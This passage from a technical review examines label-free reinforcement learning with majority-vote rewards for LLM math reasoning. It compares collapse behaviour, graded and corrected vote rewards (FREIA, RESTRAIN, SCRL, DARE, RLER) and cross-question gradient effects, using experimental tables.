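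The collapse was sudden. The vote reward and the distance from the original model both jumped at the step where test accuracy began to fall. Afterwards the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This behaviour earns the maximum reward because all samples agree.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse:

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so a labelled sample of 1% of DAPO was enough to show when to stop.
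- **Voting only once.** They took the majority answers of the untrained model and kept them as fixed labels. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy, so repeating the vote at every step added little in this experiment.
- **Using easier questions.** They kept the third of DAPO on which the untrained model agreed with itself most, a choice that needs no labels. Three passes over these questions caused no collapse, and accuracy came close to that of gold training on all of DAPO. Three passes over a third of the data amount to about 17,400 questions, well beyond the point where the full set had caused a decline, so the shorter list did not help merely by shortening training.

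The vote reward can begin to overstate accuracy well before a collapse. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions in the same order, once with the vote reward and once with a reward based on the correct answers. Accuracy on the training questions was indistinguishable between the two runs for the first 15 steps. But the gap between the average vote reward and actual accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15 over the vote run, while it stayed between 0.09 and 0.10 in the run that used correct answers.

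### Collapse under other rewards

He et al. tested whether this pattern is specific to voting. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with the hard majority reward and with four rewards based on the probabilities the model gives its own tokens. At first, training with the majority reward matched or beat training with the gold reward on three test sets. Later, the majority reward kept rising while reward accuracy and test accuracy fell.

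The other rewards failed in different ways. A reward for the probability of the whole response produced very short responses because every additional token lowers that probability. Two rewards for low token entropy produced repetitive text because repeated words are easy to predict. The hard majority reward and self-certainty, which is higher when token probabilities are further from uniform, declined most slowly, and neither collapsed during one pass over DAPO.

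He et al. then combined the most stable settings they had found and trained for longer. The model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes over the training data. They conclude that collapse is a basic limit of rewards that come from the model itself. The evidence for collapse is strong for small models trained on large, mixed sets of questions, but it is weaker for the claim that every run with such rewards must collapse, because Shafayat et al.'s run on easy questions was still improving when it ended.

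Other researchers have also observed the decline. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports it for Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, all trained on MATH. In those runs the accuracy of the majority answer dropped sharply, so voting over the trained model's samples would not have recovered the loss.

### Small and large sets of questions

He and colleagues next varied the number of training questions from 32 to 16,384. Every run had 600 steps with 32 questions each, so the total amount of training was the same. Runs with 32 or 128 questions did not collapse, while those with 512 or more did. When the 32-question and 512-question runs were repeated with three random seeds, the 32-question runs never collapsed and the 512-question runs always did.

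There are two explanations for this difference, and both may be right. He et al. suggest that a model trained on a few questions changes its behaviour only on those questions. After 600 steps, their measure of distance from the original model was 0.057 with 32 questions and about twice that with 512. Shafayat et al. point out that training on a small set soon stops by itself, because the samples for each question come to agree. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the samples disagree, so the model keeps getting updates that favour agreement, and giving every question the same answer is an easy way to reach it.

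TTRL's benchmarks contain between 30 and 500 questions, which helps to explain why its runs stayed stable. Its MATH-500 run may also have ended before a decline could begin, since it made ten passes over 500 questions, or 5,000 in total, compared with 19,200 in each of He and colleagues' runs. When He and colleagues trained on 40 AMC problems, accuracy rose and then held steady, both on those problems and on AIME 2024, which the model had not trained on. Training on 32 questions whose majority answers were almost all wrong did not cause a collapse either.

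### Sampling temperature, number of samples, mini-batch size and KL penalty

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the hard majority reward, changing one setting at a time. The standard run used a sampling temperature of 1.0, 8 samples per question, 64 questions per update and no KL penalty.

| Setting | Values | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.6 and 0.8 narrowed the answers quickly and made majority accuracy unstable. 1.2 delayed the decline but lowered the peak. 1.0 gave the best balance. |
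| Samples per question | 4, 8, 16, 32 | The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 with 16. It stayed stable for the full pass with 4 or 8. |
| Questions per update (mini-batch size) | 1 to 64 | The model collapsed within 20 steps at size 1, and more slowly at 16 and 32. Size 64 was the most stable. |
| KL penalty | none, 0.005 | The penalty brought small early gains and noisier training, and delayed the collapse by about 40 steps. |

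Taking many samples speeds up the collapse because a larger vote identifies the model's most probable answer more reliably, so nearly every vote pushes the model towards that answer. With fewer samples, less probable answers win some of the votes and partly cancel this push.

The mini-batch result has two possible causes. The model answers 64 questions per step, and at mini-batch size 1 the program makes 64 updates from those answers. He and colleagues attribute the result to outdated rewards, because by the last update the model differs from the one whose answers determined the rewards. But the model is also updated 64 times as often as it would be with one update per step. Twenty steps at size 1 contain up to 1,280 updates, similar to the roughly 1,000 that led to collapse in their most stable run. The test can't separate the two causes because it did not hold the number of updates constant.

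The weak effect of the KL penalty agrees with the earlier calculation that even a penalty of 0.04, eight times as strong, would not prevent collapse. He et al. did not report results for a penalty strong enough to limit sharpening. Such a penalty would also limit the gains.

In TTRL, a poor choice of sampling temperature or batch size caused the opposite failure. Two runs on AIME 2024 failed because the model's output stayed highly varied throughout training.

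### The Model Collapse Step

He et al. propose using the number of training steps before collapse to judge which models are worth training with correct answers. Their *Model Collapse Step* is the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% under the hard majority reward. Reward accuracy can fall that low only if nearly all samples, on nearly all questions, agree on a wrong answer.

In a comparison of seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, He and colleagues found that models that collapsed later gained more on AIME 2024 when trained with rewards for correct answers. The Model Collapse Step tracked these gains more closely than a common alternative, the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 before training. To reduce the computation needed for the test, they used a mini-batch size of 1, which brought on the collapse sooner. The seven models then collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112,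 128, 172 and 195 steps. By their estimate, the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven models with correct answers.

The result is promising, but it rests on only seven values. These form two clusters, one below 25 steps and one above 110, so the strong correlation may mainly reflect the difference between a weak group and a strong one. The gains were measured on a benchmark of only 30 problems. Calculating the measure also requires correct answers, because reward accuracy compares vote rewards with gold rewards, although He and colleagues describe the measure as label-free. A version without labels would need another sign of collapse, such as a sudden jump in the vote reward.

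### Differences between model families and subjects

The time until collapse depends strongly on the model. In He and colleagues' runs on DAPO, reward accuracy collapsed by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B and by about step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. It stayed above 80% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model similar in size to Qwen2.5-1.5B but trained on written-out reasoning. A fine-tuned version of the Llama model lasted longer than the original but also collapsed.

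In two model families, the larger model collapsed sooner. Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed before Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama variant collapsed about 40 steps before its 3-billion-parameter counterpart. He et al. suggest that larger models fit incorrect rewards faster. On TTRL's small benchmarks, however, larger models usually ended with higher accuracy. Larger size may therefore help when training is short and uses few questions, but hurt when training is long and uses many.

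*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared model families across subjects. The researchers trained each model on 1,024 problems, with 16 samples in the vote and 8 in the update. The training was not entirely label-free, because they used correct answers to select problems that the model solved in some but not all of 16 attempts. Most runs deteriorated even with this favourable selection.

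| Model | Subject | Result with the hard majority reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | Stable improvement |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Science | Temporary gains, then collapse after about 500 steps |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Science | Sudden jump in reward, then falling accuracy |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Mathematics | Falling accuracy despite a rising reward |

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had been trained on about a trillion additional tokens of mathematical text. Rahman and colleagues also count its science run as an improvement in their main discussion, but in their detailed results they describe only its mathematics run as stable.

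The collapsed Qwen2.5-3B could still solve some problems. In one response it correctly calculated that a sugar solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, and in another it derived the correct formula for the top speed of a wheel, but it gave 0 as the final answer to both. All samples gave the same answer, so they earned the full reward. Because the vote counts only final answers, training had changed the last line without removing the correct reasoning above it.

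The Llama result also shows how much depends on the choice of test questions. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 43.9% to 61.6% on MATH-500 after TTRL training on those same 500 problems. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the same model trained on other mathematics problems and got worse on the test problems. The two studies also used different numbers of samples and response lengths, so the test questions may not be the only reason the results differ. Still, a gain on the training questions is poor evidence that the model will do better on others.

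### Mathematics data and answer format

The model could have made part of these gains without learning any new mathematical skill. Its original training data may have included similar problems, or even the test problems. Before this training, it may also have been able to solve some problems but failed to finish or to present the answer in a readable form.

TTRL's results by difficulty suggest that the second explanation accounts for a good part of the gain. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium ones. It also wrote more for the easiest problems than for the hardest, averaging 2,339 tokens against 1,751, with a limit of 3,072. Many responses probably rambled or never reached a readable answer, since a lack of mathematical skill would not produce this pattern. After training, accuracy on the easiest problems was 71.2% and the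 average response was 624 tokens. A run that rewarded any readable answer would have measured this effect directly, but Zuo and colleagues did not include one.

Rahman and colleagues ran the most useful control. They started from Llama-3.2-3B-Base and prepared several versions before training with the hard majority reward:

1. Some versions first studied about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and others did not.
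2. Each version then learned from solutions to the same 43,500 problems. Half of the versions saw long written-out reasoning before the solution, and the other half saw only the finished solution.

Only the versions that had seen solutions with long reasoning improved substantially under the vote reward. The extra mathematical text made their gains larger, but it did not help the versions that had seen only finished solutions. Finished solutions also teach a model how to present an answer, so neither a good answer format nor exposure to mathematics was enough by itself to make voting work on this model.

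The control is limited because the long reasoning contained almost four times as many tokens as the finished solutions. Rahman and colleagues also kept only reasoning with correct final answers, so the successful versions had learned from labelled data before the label-free stage began.

It is harder to check whether Qwen models had already seen the test problems. Wilson and colleagues compared their 29,000 training problems with the hardest MATH-500 problems and found one exact copy and two near copies. That rules out the label-free training stage as a major source of leaked questions, but the comparison doesn't cover Alibaba's original training data. They caution that Qwen models improve even under rewards unrelated to correctness. A gain on a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from the votes, unless training with random rewards produces a smaller gain.

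### Better single answers and new problem-solving ability

Pass@1 can rise because a model gives its best answer more consistently, even if it can't solve any additional problems. TTRL provides a clear example. On AIME 2024, the sampled accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B doubled, from 7.7% to 15.8%. Under greedy decoding it was 20.0% both before and after training. (Zuo and colleagues took the earlier greedy figure from Liu and colleagues.)

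Wilson and colleagues measured the difference on problems outside the training set. After 20 steps, their two versions of Qwen3-4B-Base had the following gains on MATH-500, in percentage points:

| Reward | Gain in single-sample accuracy | Gain in maj@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard majority reward | 23.7 | 2.6 |
| Gold reward | 26.2 | 9.9 |

Rewarding agreement with the majority vote produced about 90% of the gain from rewarding correct answers when measured by single samples, but about a quarter when measured by maj@64. Vote training therefore mostly taught the model to produce in one response what the untrained model could already produce by voting. The experiment trained only one model, and only briefly. After 10 steps, the advantage of rewarding correct answers was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

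Some improvement does go beyond the original majority answers. He and colleagues drew 1,024 samples per question from two untrained models, enough to identify nearly all of their most probable answers. They then compared the accuracy of those answers with pass@1 after TTRL. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B the figures were 50.8% and 68.1%, and for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B they were 37.3% and 48.9%. (They label the benchmark AIME 2024, but the trained scores are identical to TTRL's AMC scores, so it is probably AMC.)

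If training had only made each model certain of its original majority answers, pass@1 could not have exceeded the first figure in each pair. At least 17 points of the larger model's accuracy must come from questions where its most probable answer was originally wrong. Under the one-question theory, this could happen only through chance in sampling. However, when a language model learns from one question, this also changes how it responds to others, including how often it finishes its response.

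He and colleagues conclude that the trained model solves a broader range of problems. The comparison does not establish this, because the untrained model may already have produced the correct answer in a minority of its samples. To show a new ability, the trained model would have to solve problems that the untrained model fails in a very large number of attempts. Pass@k is a closer test, but the results are limited. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, Wilson and colleagues found nearly the same pass@64 after 10 steps of training with votes (86.2%) as with correct answers (85.5%). The pass@32 results in Hwang and Hwang's 200-step runs suggest that longer training may narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

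## Training experiments with graded and corrected vote rewards

Long training with the hard majority reward usually ends in collapse, so several groups have tried to keep more of the information in the vote. They grade the reward, penalise weak votes or add a bonus for rare answers. Most of their methods beat TTRL, but most also change several things at once. When researchers changed little except how soft the reward was, the softer version did slightly better, about as well, or worse.

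### Five sharpening exponents in FREIA

The closest test of vote temperature comes from FREIA. Huang, Shi and colleagues trained three small models on 12,000 MATH problems, sampling eight answers per question, and tried five values of the sharpening exponent $\alpha$. The table gives average percent accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 4 | TTRL |
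|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 37.7 | 38.4 | 38.5 | 38.0 | 37.2 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 28.6 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 30.0 | 29.2 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.7 | 45.3 | 45.9 | 45.4 | 44.3 | 45.4 |

All three models did best with an exponent of $\alpha = 2$, where FREIA beat TTRL by 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 points. At 0.5 and 4, FREIA did worse than TTRL on every model, so a poor choice of exponent more than cancels the method's gain.

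The differences between $\alpha$ values of 1, 2 and 3 are too small to show which is best. Two of the six benchmarks have only 30 problems, so one problem moves the average by more than half a point. For the DeepSeek model, nearly all of the improvement from $\alpha = 1$ to $\alpha = 2$ comes from one AIME 2024 problem.

This test also does not isolate the plain softmax vote reward, because FREIA uses the sharpened weights in its reward for rare answers and in its confidence measure.

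FREIA also rescales the advantages. It shrinks the positive ones when a few samples earn unusually high rewards, and the negative ones when a few earn unusually low rewards. Without this step, the graded reward scored 0.2 to 0.8 points below TTRL. Without the reward for rare answers, the method scored 1.0 to 1.9 points below TTRL. Removing that reward leaves the hard majority reward with rescaled advantages, because the confidence factor is the same for the whole group and cancels. The two parts together beat TTRL by about half a point.

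### The frequency reward against the hard majority reward

In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared the two rewards directly, using GRPO with division by the standard deviation. They trained one model on DAPO and two on synthetic arithmetic problems, which the models could not have seen before. The table gives single-sample accuracy in percent.

| Model and training data | Untrained | Frequency reward | Hard majority reward | Gold reward |
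|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 25.7 | 27.1 | 33.0 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, arithmetic | 41.5 | 56.9 | 57.4 | 93.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, arithmetic | 30.7 | 47.5 | 48.4 | 70.2 |

The hard majority reward did better in all three comparisons in the table and in a fourth, in which several models voted together (67.6% against 65.8%). The two arithmetic gaps are below one point. The DAPO gap is larger, but accuracy in that experiment was unstable. Accuracy under the hard majority reward had a standard deviation of nearly 6 points among the checkpoints (saved versions of the model) nearest the best one, about as large as the gap.

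The softer frequency reward did not reliably keep the answers varied either. On DAPO, pass@8 fell from 54.8% before training to 47.1% with the hard majority reward and 31.6% with the frequency reward. On arithmetic, pass@16 was about two points higher with the frequency reward than with the majority reward, but both left it more than 20 points below the untrained model's. These results fit the earlier calculation that a graded reward hardly weakens the push towards the majority answer once GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

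Tan and colleagues also proved that if the majority answer is wrong and the correct answer comes second, the graded frequency reward gives advantages closer to those under the gold reward than the hard majority reward does. If the correct answer ranks lower, either reward can be closer. If the majority answer is right, the hard majority reward equals the gold reward, so a graded reward can only add error. The proof therefore guarantees a benefit only on questions where the correct answer comes second, and these may be rare. In Li and Long's MATH-500 test of gpt-4.1-mini, the correct answer appeared among the samples in only about a quarter of the cases with a wrong majority.

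The same researchers also tried fixed mixtures of the two rewards:

$$r_i = (1-h)\, f_{a_i} + h\,\mathbf{1}(a_i = \hat a)$$

Here $h$ is the weight of the hard majority reward. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, accuracy was 27.1% at $h = 0$, 32.7% at 0.5, 33.5% at 0.7 and 33.0% at 1. These settings coarsely vary the softness of the reward, and accuracy is nearly flat from 0.5 upwards. The advantages explain why. For the group with 7, 4, 3 and 2 votes, $h = 0.5$ gives advantages of 1.13, −0.80, −0.90 and −1.00, almost the same as the log-share softmax with $\alpha = 4$. The experiment therefore has no setting close to $\alpha = 2$, where FREIA did best.

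A small result in favour of softness comes from Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, DARE, gives each answer a reward based on its vote count $n_a$ and on $u_a$, the average token entropy of the responses that reach it:

$$w_a = \frac{n_a/u_a}{\sum_b n_b/u_b}$$

Like TTRL, DARE trains on the test questions. With this reward alone, two small models scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher on AIME 2024 and AMC than with TTRL. On AIME, that gain is about a quarter of one problem. On AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 48.0% with this reward and 47.3% with TTRL, but Zuo and colleagues had reported 48.9% for TTRL with the same model.

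The token entropy also carries information that the votes lack. *What If Consensus Lies?* measured an average entropy of 0.208 for Qwen2.5-3B's correct responses to AIME 2024 problems and 0.288 for its incorrect ones. Even DARE's small gain may therefore come from the entropy rather than from its soft rewards.

### Mixing hard and soft rewards question by question

A fixed mixture treats a 15-to-1 vote and a scattered vote alike. RLER, the full method of Tan and colleagues, chooses the mixture separately for each question. Several copies of the model train on different questions, and all of them vote on every question. The weight $h$ equals the majority answer's vote share, adjusted for the probabilities the models gave to the tokens in their responses. The reward is nearly hard when the vote is confident and softer when it is scattered. RLER also trains on fewer samples of the majority answer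 when confidence is low. At the end, RLER merges the copies into one model.

RLER reached 37.5% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, compared with 35.3% for Co-rewarding, the best competing label-free method, and 38.9% for the gold reward. The next table shows the effect of the mixture separately from that of the rest of the method.

| Weight of the hard majority reward | One model | Full RLER |
|---|---|---|
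| Fixed at 0.5 | 32.7 | 36.2 |
| Fixed at 0.7 | 33.5 | 36.6 |
| Decreasing during training | 33.6 | not tested |
| Chosen per question, simplified | 35.3 | not tested |
| Chosen per question, full version | 36.0 | 37.5 |

Choosing the weight separately for each question added 2.5 points over the better fixed weight with one model, and 0.9 points in full RLER. Part of the gain may come from the token probabilities, which the fixed mixtures do not use.

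Pooling the votes of several models helped more. On arithmetic with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the hard majority reward gave 57.4%. A mixture chosen per question raised this to 63.2%, while pooled votes with a hard reward raised it to 67.6%. Combining the two gave 69.6%, and also selecting samples raised this to 71.5%. Copies trained on different questions make partly different mistakes, so their pooled vote depends less on any one copy's errors.

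Huang, Shi and colleagues ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, mixing the hard majority reward with their reward for rare answers. Fixed majority weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 gave 36.1%, 37.1% and 37.8%, all below TTRL's 38.1%. Choosing the weight separately for each question gave 38.5%.

### Treating every answer as a possible label

Yu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RESTRAIN*, report by far the largest benefit from a softer vote. For each distinct answer in a group, their program computes the GRPO update that would follow if that answer were correct. It then averages these updates with weights that grow with the vote share:

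$$w_a = \frac{g(f_a)}{\sum_b g(f_b)}, \qquad g(f) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(1-f)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The width $\sigma$ acts as a vote temperature. When $\sigma$ is near zero, only the majority answer counts, and when it is very large, all answers count equally. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 DAPO problems with eight values of $\sigma$, keeping the rest of the method fixed, and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks.

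| σ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 37.5 | 40.0 | 42.2 | 51.0 | 37.0 | 36.6 | 35.8 | 37.6 |

The untrained model scored 38.0%, compared with 42.2% after TTRL and 51.4% after training with gold rewards. A width of 0.5 therefore nearly matched gold rewards, while every width of 1 or more left the model worse than before training.

The sweep varies more than the shape of the reward, because standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation separately for each label, *before* the weights apply. Updates for different labels then partly cancel. Leaving aside GRPO's limit on update size, the combined advantage of a sample with answer $a$ is

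$$A_a = \frac{w_a}{\sqrt{f_a(1-f_a)}} \;-\; \sum_b w_b \sqrt{\frac{f_b}{1-f_b}}$$

For the group with 7, 4, 3 and 2 votes, this gives:

| σ | 7 votes | 4 votes | 3 votes | 2 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.13 | −0.88 | −0.88 | −0.88 |
| 0.25 | 0.82 | −0.55 | −0.68 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | −0.09 | −0.14 | −0.16 |
| 1 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| ∞ | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

At a width of 0.5, the majority answer's advantage is less than a seventh of its value under the hard majority reward, but in a group that splits 14 to 2, the advantages keep 64% of their size. The best setting thus works largely by taking small steps on contested questions and larger steps on questions with a clear winner. A softmax vote reward in standard GRPO does not do this, because the division by the standard deviation comes last.

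In the table, the rarest answer has the largest advantage at a width of 1, so training promotes the answers with the least support. This may explain why accuracy drops so sharply between widths of 0.5 and 1.

Widths of 0 and 0.1 produce almost identical weights unless answers tie, yet their scores differ by 2.5 points. This difference gives a rough idea of how much results vary between runs, so the exact scores are uncertain.

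RESTRAIN also beat TTRL on other models, usually by less:

| Model | TTRL | RESTRAIN | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.2 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| OctoThinker-8B (based on Llama) | 30.6 | 35.8 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40.5 | 44.6 | 45.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 26.8 | 30.2 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.3 | 20.6 | 21.8 |

The first two rows average scores over four mathematics and two science benchmarks, and the other rows average scores over five mathematics benchmarks. One science benchmark, MMLU STEM, accounts for 3.6 of the 8.8 points that Qwen3-4B-Base gained. Much of the rest reflects RESTRAIN's more stable training. Its accuracy on MATH-500 kept rising for more than a thousand steps, while TTRL's began to fall after about 50.

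### Skipping or penalising weak votes

A training program can also withhold all rewards when the vote is weak. To estimate how much this could help, Tan and colleagues used the correct answers to fix errors in the hard majority reward on arithmetic. Without these fixes, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached 57.6%. Removing 10%, 30%, 50% and 100% of the rewards given to wrong answers raised this to 66.6%, 75.4%, 83.1% and 96.0%, respectively. Rewarding every correct sample that had gone unrewarded raised it only to 74.8%. In this setting, removing rewards for wrong answers helped more than rewarding correct minority answers. The main argument for graded rewards is that they give credit to those minority answers.

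Without labels, a training method can only estimate which rewards are undeserved. RESTRAIN treats the vote on a question as too weak if no answer gets at least three of the 16 votes. It then sets all rewards for that question to zero and gives every sample an advantage of −1. When Yu and colleagues set this penalty to zero, so that training skipped such questions, the average score for Qwen3-4B-Base fell from 51.0% to 41.7%, slightly below TTRL's. Doubling the original penalty lowered the average to 39.1%.

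Neither the soft weights nor the penalty produced the gain alone. Soft weights without the penalty gave 42.1%, and the penalty with a hard vote gave 37.5%. The method is also sensitive to the number of matching answers required. Changing this threshold from three to two gave 42.5%, and changing it to five gave 43.0%. The reported scores for a threshold of eight exactly match those without soft weights on all six benchmarks, so one of these two results is probably a copying error.

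Averaged over many groups, the penalty pushes the model towards giving the same answer at least three times. The probability of a group is the product of the probabilities of its samples, so making every sample in scattered groups less likely makes those groups less likely too. Yu and colleagues describe the penalty as encouraging the model to explore other lines of reasoning, but its average effect is closer to the opposite.

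RESTRAIN's third component gives each question a fixed weight that depends on how strongly the untrained model agreed with itself. Removing these weights lowered the overall average to 47.7% but left the average of the four mathematics benchmarks unchanged, at about 46%. The weights mainly helped keep training stable. Without them, accuracy dropped sharply after 1,500 steps. With weights recalculated from the current model instead, training collapsed after about 100 steps. Shafayat and colleagues had likewise found that training was more stable with fixed votes from the untrained model than with repeated votes.

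SCRL, the method in *What If Consensus Lies?*, is stricter about rewarding the majority answer, which must have at least 37.5% of the votes and lead the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. The group with 7, 4, 3 and 2 votes meets both conditions, but one with 6, 5, 3 and 2 fails because the lead is only one vote. SCRL also gives a negative reward to answers that have less than 12.5% of the votes and above-average token entropy. The rationale is that wrong answers are easier to recognise than right ones. In training on AMC, these negative labels were almost always correct.

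The last part of SCRL's reward is a small entropy term. When a group has no positive or negative labels, the samples' rewards differ only in this term, and dividing by the standard deviation scales those differences up to full size. SCRL therefore still trains on these questions, moving the model towards answers whose responses have low entropy.

With 32 samples in the vote, SCRL raised the average over five benchmarks from TTRL's 33.1% to 34.7% for Qwen2.5-3B, and from 41.6% to 49.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most of the second gain comes from Minerva, a set of science-based mathematics problems on which TTRL peaked at 14.5% and then deteriorated. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 2.8 points. Removing parts of SCRL from the smaller model gave these results:

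| Version | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 2.6 | 39.4 |
| SCRL | 8.4 | 41.5 |
| Without thresholds for the majority answer | 3.9 | 41.8 |
| Without negative labels | 1.2 | 37.7 |
| Negative labels without the entropy condition | 3.6 | 39.3 |
| Rewards of +1, 0 and −1 instead of graded ones | 5.1 | 39.8 |

The negative labels mattered most. The thresholds helped on the hard benchmark but not on the easier one, where the majority answer is more often right. The AIME scores come from very few problems, each worth 3.3 points.

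The last row mostly tests the effect of weaker penalties, not softness itself. If a group has a positive label and no negative ones, a graded reward and a reward of 1 give the same advantages, apart from the entropy term. Grading matters when a group has both kinds of label, because it makes the penalties much weaker relative to the positive reward.

Strict thresholds can also leave a model with too little to learn from. On Minerva, SCRL did worse than TTRL with Qwen2.5-3B (29.5% against 31.6%). The model's answers varied widely, partly because it wrote the same quantity in different forms or rounded it differently. As a result, few majorities met the thresholds.

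PC-Dr.DPO, the preference-training method of Wang, Wang and colleagues, performed best in 24 of 30 settings. Its vote-dependent temperature reweights pairs of responses instead of dividing a reward among the answers. The result is therefore evidence for taking the strength of a vote into account, but not for using a softer vote reward.

### Bonuses for rare and novel responses

DARE adds two components to its graded reward. One is a bonus for answers that are rare but have low token entropy. The other, pruning, removes answers whose weight falls below a threshold. Du and colleagues tested them separately:

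| Version | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | Same model, AMC | Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | Same model, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 15.8 | 47.3 | 24.0 | 52.9 |
| Graded reward | 16.6 | 48.0 | 24.7 | 53.8 |
| Graded reward and bonus | 17.2 | 48.1 | 24.3 | 54.9 |
| Graded reward and pruning | 17.5 | 49.3 | 25.6 | 54.8 |
| Full DARE | 19.8 | 50.2 | 26.3 | 55.7 |

Pruning added about one point every time, while the effect of the bonus ranged from −0.4 to +1.1 points. Full DARE scored 2.3 to 4.0 points higher than TTRL, and less than one point of that gain came from the graded reward. Over five benchmarks, its average gain was 2.6 and 2.0 points on these two models, but only 0.6 on Qwen3-4B and 0.9 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

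EVOL-RL, the method in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, rewards variety in the reasoning rather than in the final answer. Responses with the majority answer always earn more than the others. Within each of the two groups, a response earns more if its reasoning differs in meaning from that of the other responses. Qwen3-4B-Base trained with EVOL-RL on the AIME 2024 questions reached a pass@1 of 16.4% on AIME 2025, against 4.6% with TTRL, and a pass@16 of 37.9%, against 18.5%. These are large gains on new questions, but they can't be attributed to the reward for varied reasoning alone, because EVOL-RL also adds an entropy regulariser and changes GRPO's limits on update size.

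When Huang, Shi and colleagues removed the majority reward from FREIA, leaving a reward that favoured the least common answers, the three models scored 3.3 to 4.0 points below the full method but still 1.3 to 2.0 points above the untrained models. Some of the improvement in these experiments therefore does not depend on the majority being right. It may come from changes such as finishing responses more often, which almost any reward for a readable answer would encourage.

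### The missing sweep of vote temperature

Graded rewards alone explain little of the gain over TTRL. The frequency reward did worse than the hard majority reward in all four of Tan and colleagues' comparisons, and DARE's graded reward added less than a point. Changing how training handles weak votes had larger effects, as with SCRL's negative labels and RESTRAIN's combination of small steps and penalties. Skipping weak votes was not enough in RESTRAIN. The evidence on exploration is mixed, with a large gain from EVOL-RL's full recipe and a small, irregular one from DARE's exploration bonus.

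Collapse makes all of these comparisons harder to interpret. If TTRL deteriorates early in a long run, any change that slows training on contested questions will look better at the end, whether or not it gives correct answers more credit. A lower learning rate might produce part of the gain, but none of these comparisons includes that control.

Nobody has varied the temperature of a plain softmax vote reward while holding everything else fixed. FREIA's sweep includes a reward for rare answers, RESTRAIN's includes penalties and changes the step size, and RLER's fixed mixtures jump from the frequency reward to one that is almost hard. A clean experiment would train one model on the same questions with the hard majority reward and with exponents such as 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 4. It would need groups of at least 16 samples, because smaller groups often have too few different vote counts for the temperature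 to matter. Each setting would be run with and without the division by the standard deviation, using learning rates that equalise the average step in the runs without it. Several random seeds per setting would show whether differences of half a point, like those in FREIA, are real.

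## Gradient measurements: how wrong votes add up across questions

Training on majority votes can correct wrong majority answers, even though a vote adds no knowledge about its own question. Wilson and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base on the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, which it did not train on. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps with the hard majority reward, 13 of those 66 (19.7%) had a correct majority answer. Resampling the trained model turned a wrong majority into a right one in 7.3% of cases, so chance explains less than half of the corrections. Of the 68 problems that started with a correct majority, three lost it.

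These corrections must come from updates on other questions. Wilson and colleagues therefore study how a whole batch of votes changes the language model, while the mathematical models above cover one question at a time.

### One update for many questions

A training step adds up the gradients from every question in the batch and updates the shared parameters once. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a question's own gradient changed the model's output on that question only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a step along another question's gradient. In a model with separate scores for each question, a step along another question's gradient would not change the output on that question at all.

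The table gives the share of the change in a question's output that comes from its own gradient, in percent.

| Model | 8 questions per batch | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 9.8 | 3.4 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 3.4 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.7 | 25.7 | 0.83 | not measured |

With 64 or more questions, the share is below 1%. This figure understates a question's own influence because the measure of change is quadratic. A step ten times smaller made the measured change a hundred times smaller. On a linear scale, 0.09% corresponds to 3% and 0.83% to about 9%, which is still a small part of one update.

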